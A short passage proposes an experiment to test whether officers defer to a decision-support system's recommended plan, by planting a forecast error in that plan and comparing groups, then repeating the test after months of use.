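An experiment could test whether officers defer to the system's recommendation. Researchers would give officers the same plans for the same front, mark one plan as recommended for half the officers, and plant an error in that plan's forecast, such as leaving out displaced families in a school. If the officers who saw the recommendation chose the flawed plan far more often, they would be deferring. If both groups missed the error equally often, the fault would lie in how the screen presents the forecast. The researchers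 should repeat the test after the officers have used the system for some months, because officers who are alert on the first day may not stay alert.
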